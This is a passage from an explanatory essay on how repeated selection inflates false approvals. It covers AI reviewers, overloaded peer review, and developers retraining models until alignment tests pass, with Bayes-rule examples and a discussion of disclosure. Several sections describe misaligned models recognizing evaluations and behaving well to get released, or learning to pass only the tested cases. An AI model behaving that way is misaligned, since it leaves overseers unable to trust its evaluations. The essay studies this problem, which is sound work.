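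In another test, Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and changed them so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It caught these blatant flaws, but it had approved about a third of the plans that reviewers considered weak. This fits what Bowkis and colleagues expect, that the surviving errors are mostly subtle. The plans came from people who weren't trying to fool a language model, so the judge might approve more weak plans from an agent trained to win its approval.

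Human reviewers are struggling with the volume of work. The blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that the latest submission round for ACL, a language-processing conference, drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. Jessica describes a "review death spiral", in which hurried reviewing becomes noisier and gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky.

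A death spiral lowers precision because higher volume changes the rates that the simplest model of search holds fixed. Suppose a journal gets 1,000 papers, 30% of them good, and its reviewers approve 80% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. It publishes 70 bad papers, and its precision, the share of published papers that are good, is 77%. Now suppose submissions triple, the share of good papers falls to 20%, and hurried reviewers still approve 80% of the good papers but now approve 20% of the bad ones. The journal then publishes 480 bad papers, and its precision falls to 50%.

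TMLR is responding by limiting submissions per author, which directly reduces how many papers each author can try on reviewers. Jessica also considers AI tools that check papers before human review. She sees tests for fake citations or missing code as fairly uncontroversial, but she is more wary of tools that treat robustness checks or statistical significance as signs of good science, because authors will write papers to pass those tools. She expects authors to find ways around any automated policy, so she asks developers to state the assumptions behind each check.

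### Discarding failures or training against the test

Developers who test models for alignment face the same choice between filtering and shaping. Suppose 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned model, and an alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, throws it away if it fails, and repeats until one passes.

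Retraining a model until it passes is resampling until approval, so Bayes' rule applies. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass, training may well produce that change. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is little evidence of alignment. If training against the test doesn't make models more aligned, a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

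The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training responds to the penalty. Training against the test could also produce more aligned models. If it starts early, while the model is too weak to fake good behavior, it might instill values that last as the model becomes more capable.

Holding a test back from training and using it only to discard failures isn't always best. By Bayes' rule, if training against the test makes every model pass, it gives better results only when it raises the base rate from 10% to above 50%. If training instead raises the false-positive rate f from 10% to 30% and leaves the true-positive rate τ at 90%, the base rate only has to rise above 25%. But measuring these rates requires a better standard than the test, so a developer who trains against the test may not find out which case applies.

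A developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting a model that passes. If none does, the developer may be tempted to release one that failed, so raising the base rate can be worthwhile even if it makes the test somewhat less reliable.

The 50% figure also depends on optimistic assumptions. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several good tests with independent errors would help, but tests designed by the same people may have the same gaps.

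### When training methods succeed or fail together

A more serious problem is that training methods probably aren't independent. They come from the same research community and use similar data, so perhaps most of them work or almost none do. In that case, we can learn a lot about the model that finally passes from the number of failed attempts.

The table compares three situations. In each, a method picked at random has a 10% chance of working, and the test has the same error rates as before. In the first, each method works or fails independently of the others. In the second, there is a 20% chance that half of all methods work and an 80% chance that none do. In the third, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do.

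| First model to pass | Independent methods | Half work or none do | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 3rd | 50% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 5th | 50% | 10% | 0.02% |

Each percentage is the chance that the passing model is aligned. When methods succeed or fail together, each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so a late pass is probably a false approval. The same is true on coding tasks of mixed difficulty.

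A sensible developer would learn from the failures, perhaps by using cheap trial runs to find which training methods fail most often and dropping those before the expensive run. This should work better than picking methods at random, but it makes the search adaptive, so the developer may end up with methods that are only good at passing.

Real development falls somewhere between discarding failures and training directly against a test. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticizes the procedure Anthropic described for its Claude 4 models. In nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model, used the results to guide training, and released a snapshot once enough tests passed. The released model could then be a "lucky roll", meaning that closely related models would often fail similar tests. It might have learned to behave well only in the tested cases, or recognized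 the tests and behaved well to get released.

Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's report replied in the discussion. One said the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team hadn't deliberately set any tests aside until the end, but it gave less weight to those that had strongly influenced training. The other said that testers kept changing their methods to find new problems and that the team hadn't iterated very hard against the assessment. This second co-author accepted that the same concern applies to testers, because a team could also keep training until its best testers can't find anything wrong.

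Both said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The second co-author based the case for release mainly on the model's limited ability to cause catastrophic harm, which is a different kind of evidence. That argument will weaken as models become more capable.

### Does selection eventually defeat every test?

Some critics argue more broadly that nearly every scheme for aligning AI will fail because of *Goodhart's curse*, a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Most schemes involve building a system, observing whether it seems aligned, and adjusting or replacing it if it doesn't. These observations contain errors, so selecting on them favors systems that the errors make look more aligned than they are. These critics think enough selection will make any gap between appearing aligned and being aligned disastrous.

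The critics are right about the bias, but it can be harmless. Someone who buys the best-looking apples in a shop will on average find them slightly worse than expected, but will still eat better apples than someone who picks at random. A system that only ranked its options, without estimating their value, would make the same choices without overestimating anything.

As with best-of-N, whether stronger selection does harm depends on the test's errors. The claim that it does harm is most convincing for misaligned models that can recognize a test and behave well on purpose, because the models that the test should reject then score too high.

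The claim that Goodhart's curse defeats most proposals is too strong without further assumptions about the errors, the amount of selection and the base rate. Its defenders argue that gentler selection only weakens the bias, and that with a superintelligent system even a small remaining error would grow until it mattered. But a quantilizer puts a fixed limit on the harm, which is useful if dangerous candidates are rare to begin with.

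### What developers disclose about the search

An outsider judging a model that passed would want to know how many others the developer tested first. Recent documents describe the tested model more clearly than the search that produced it. xAI reports in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran all its evaluations on a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved late in training. In the model evaluations section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it takes snapshots at various points during training and that results come from the final ones unless otherwise specified. Neither statement gives the number of versions tested or how many failed.

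Developers do disclose other problems with their tests. In a report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Such disclosures help readers judge the tests, but to judge the selection, readers would also need to know how many candidates were tested.

New kinds of safety documents could include a record of attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November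 2026, outlines safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release, with alignment testing at the staff stage. If models can fail and try again at several stages, a useful record would count the attempts at each one.

Suppose a developer reported testing 20 versions of a model with a test that passes 10% of misaligned models. If all 20 were misaligned and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. If the versions were so similar that they all passed or all failed, the chance would be 10%. So if every version was misaligned, a reader who knew how many were tested but not how similar they were could only put the chance of a false approval between 10% and 88%.

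The number of passes would add information about the base rate. If a share s of all tested models passes, the base rate is

p = (s − f) / (τ − f)

With τ = 90% and f = 10%, suppose 10 of 20 independently trained models pass. The estimated base rate is 50%, and a model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned. If only 2 of 20 pass, the estimated base rate is zero, because 20 misaligned models would produce 2 passes on average. Twenty models are too few for a firm conclusion, though. In the second case, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 1% to 32%, and at the top of that range a passing model would have a 77% chance of being aligned.

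Readers would also need to know what the developer learned from each test. Suppose the test measures how often a model misbehaves in 500 randomly drawn scenarios, which the developer reuses for every model. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of 6 percentage points. If the developer learns only pass or fail and stops at the first pass, the margin for up to 20 models is 8 points. If the developer continues after passes and uses every verdict to choose the next model, the margin for 20 models is 13 points. If the developer reads the transcripts and fixes the problems they reveal, the number of possible histories is too large for this method to give a useful margin. REUSE limits what the agent learns from the holdout for this reason.

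These margins account only for chance in which scenarios the developer drew. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognized that it was being evaluated, and that its reasoning didn't always show this. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, every score will be too favorable, and adjusting for the number of attempts can't correct that. A different kind of test might, especially one that never guided training. nostalgebraist suggests giving developers the results of some evaluations much less often, ideally only once, when all other work is done. But if the model fails and the developers try to fix the problem, that test has started to guide training too.

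The same disclosure would help with safety arguments written by AI agents. Suppose reviewers approve 5% of unsound arguments, and an agent keeps writing new ones for a model that is in fact unsafe. With 20 independent attempts, reviewers will approve at least one argument 64% of the time. A reader who sees only the approved argument can't tell how many attempts came before it.
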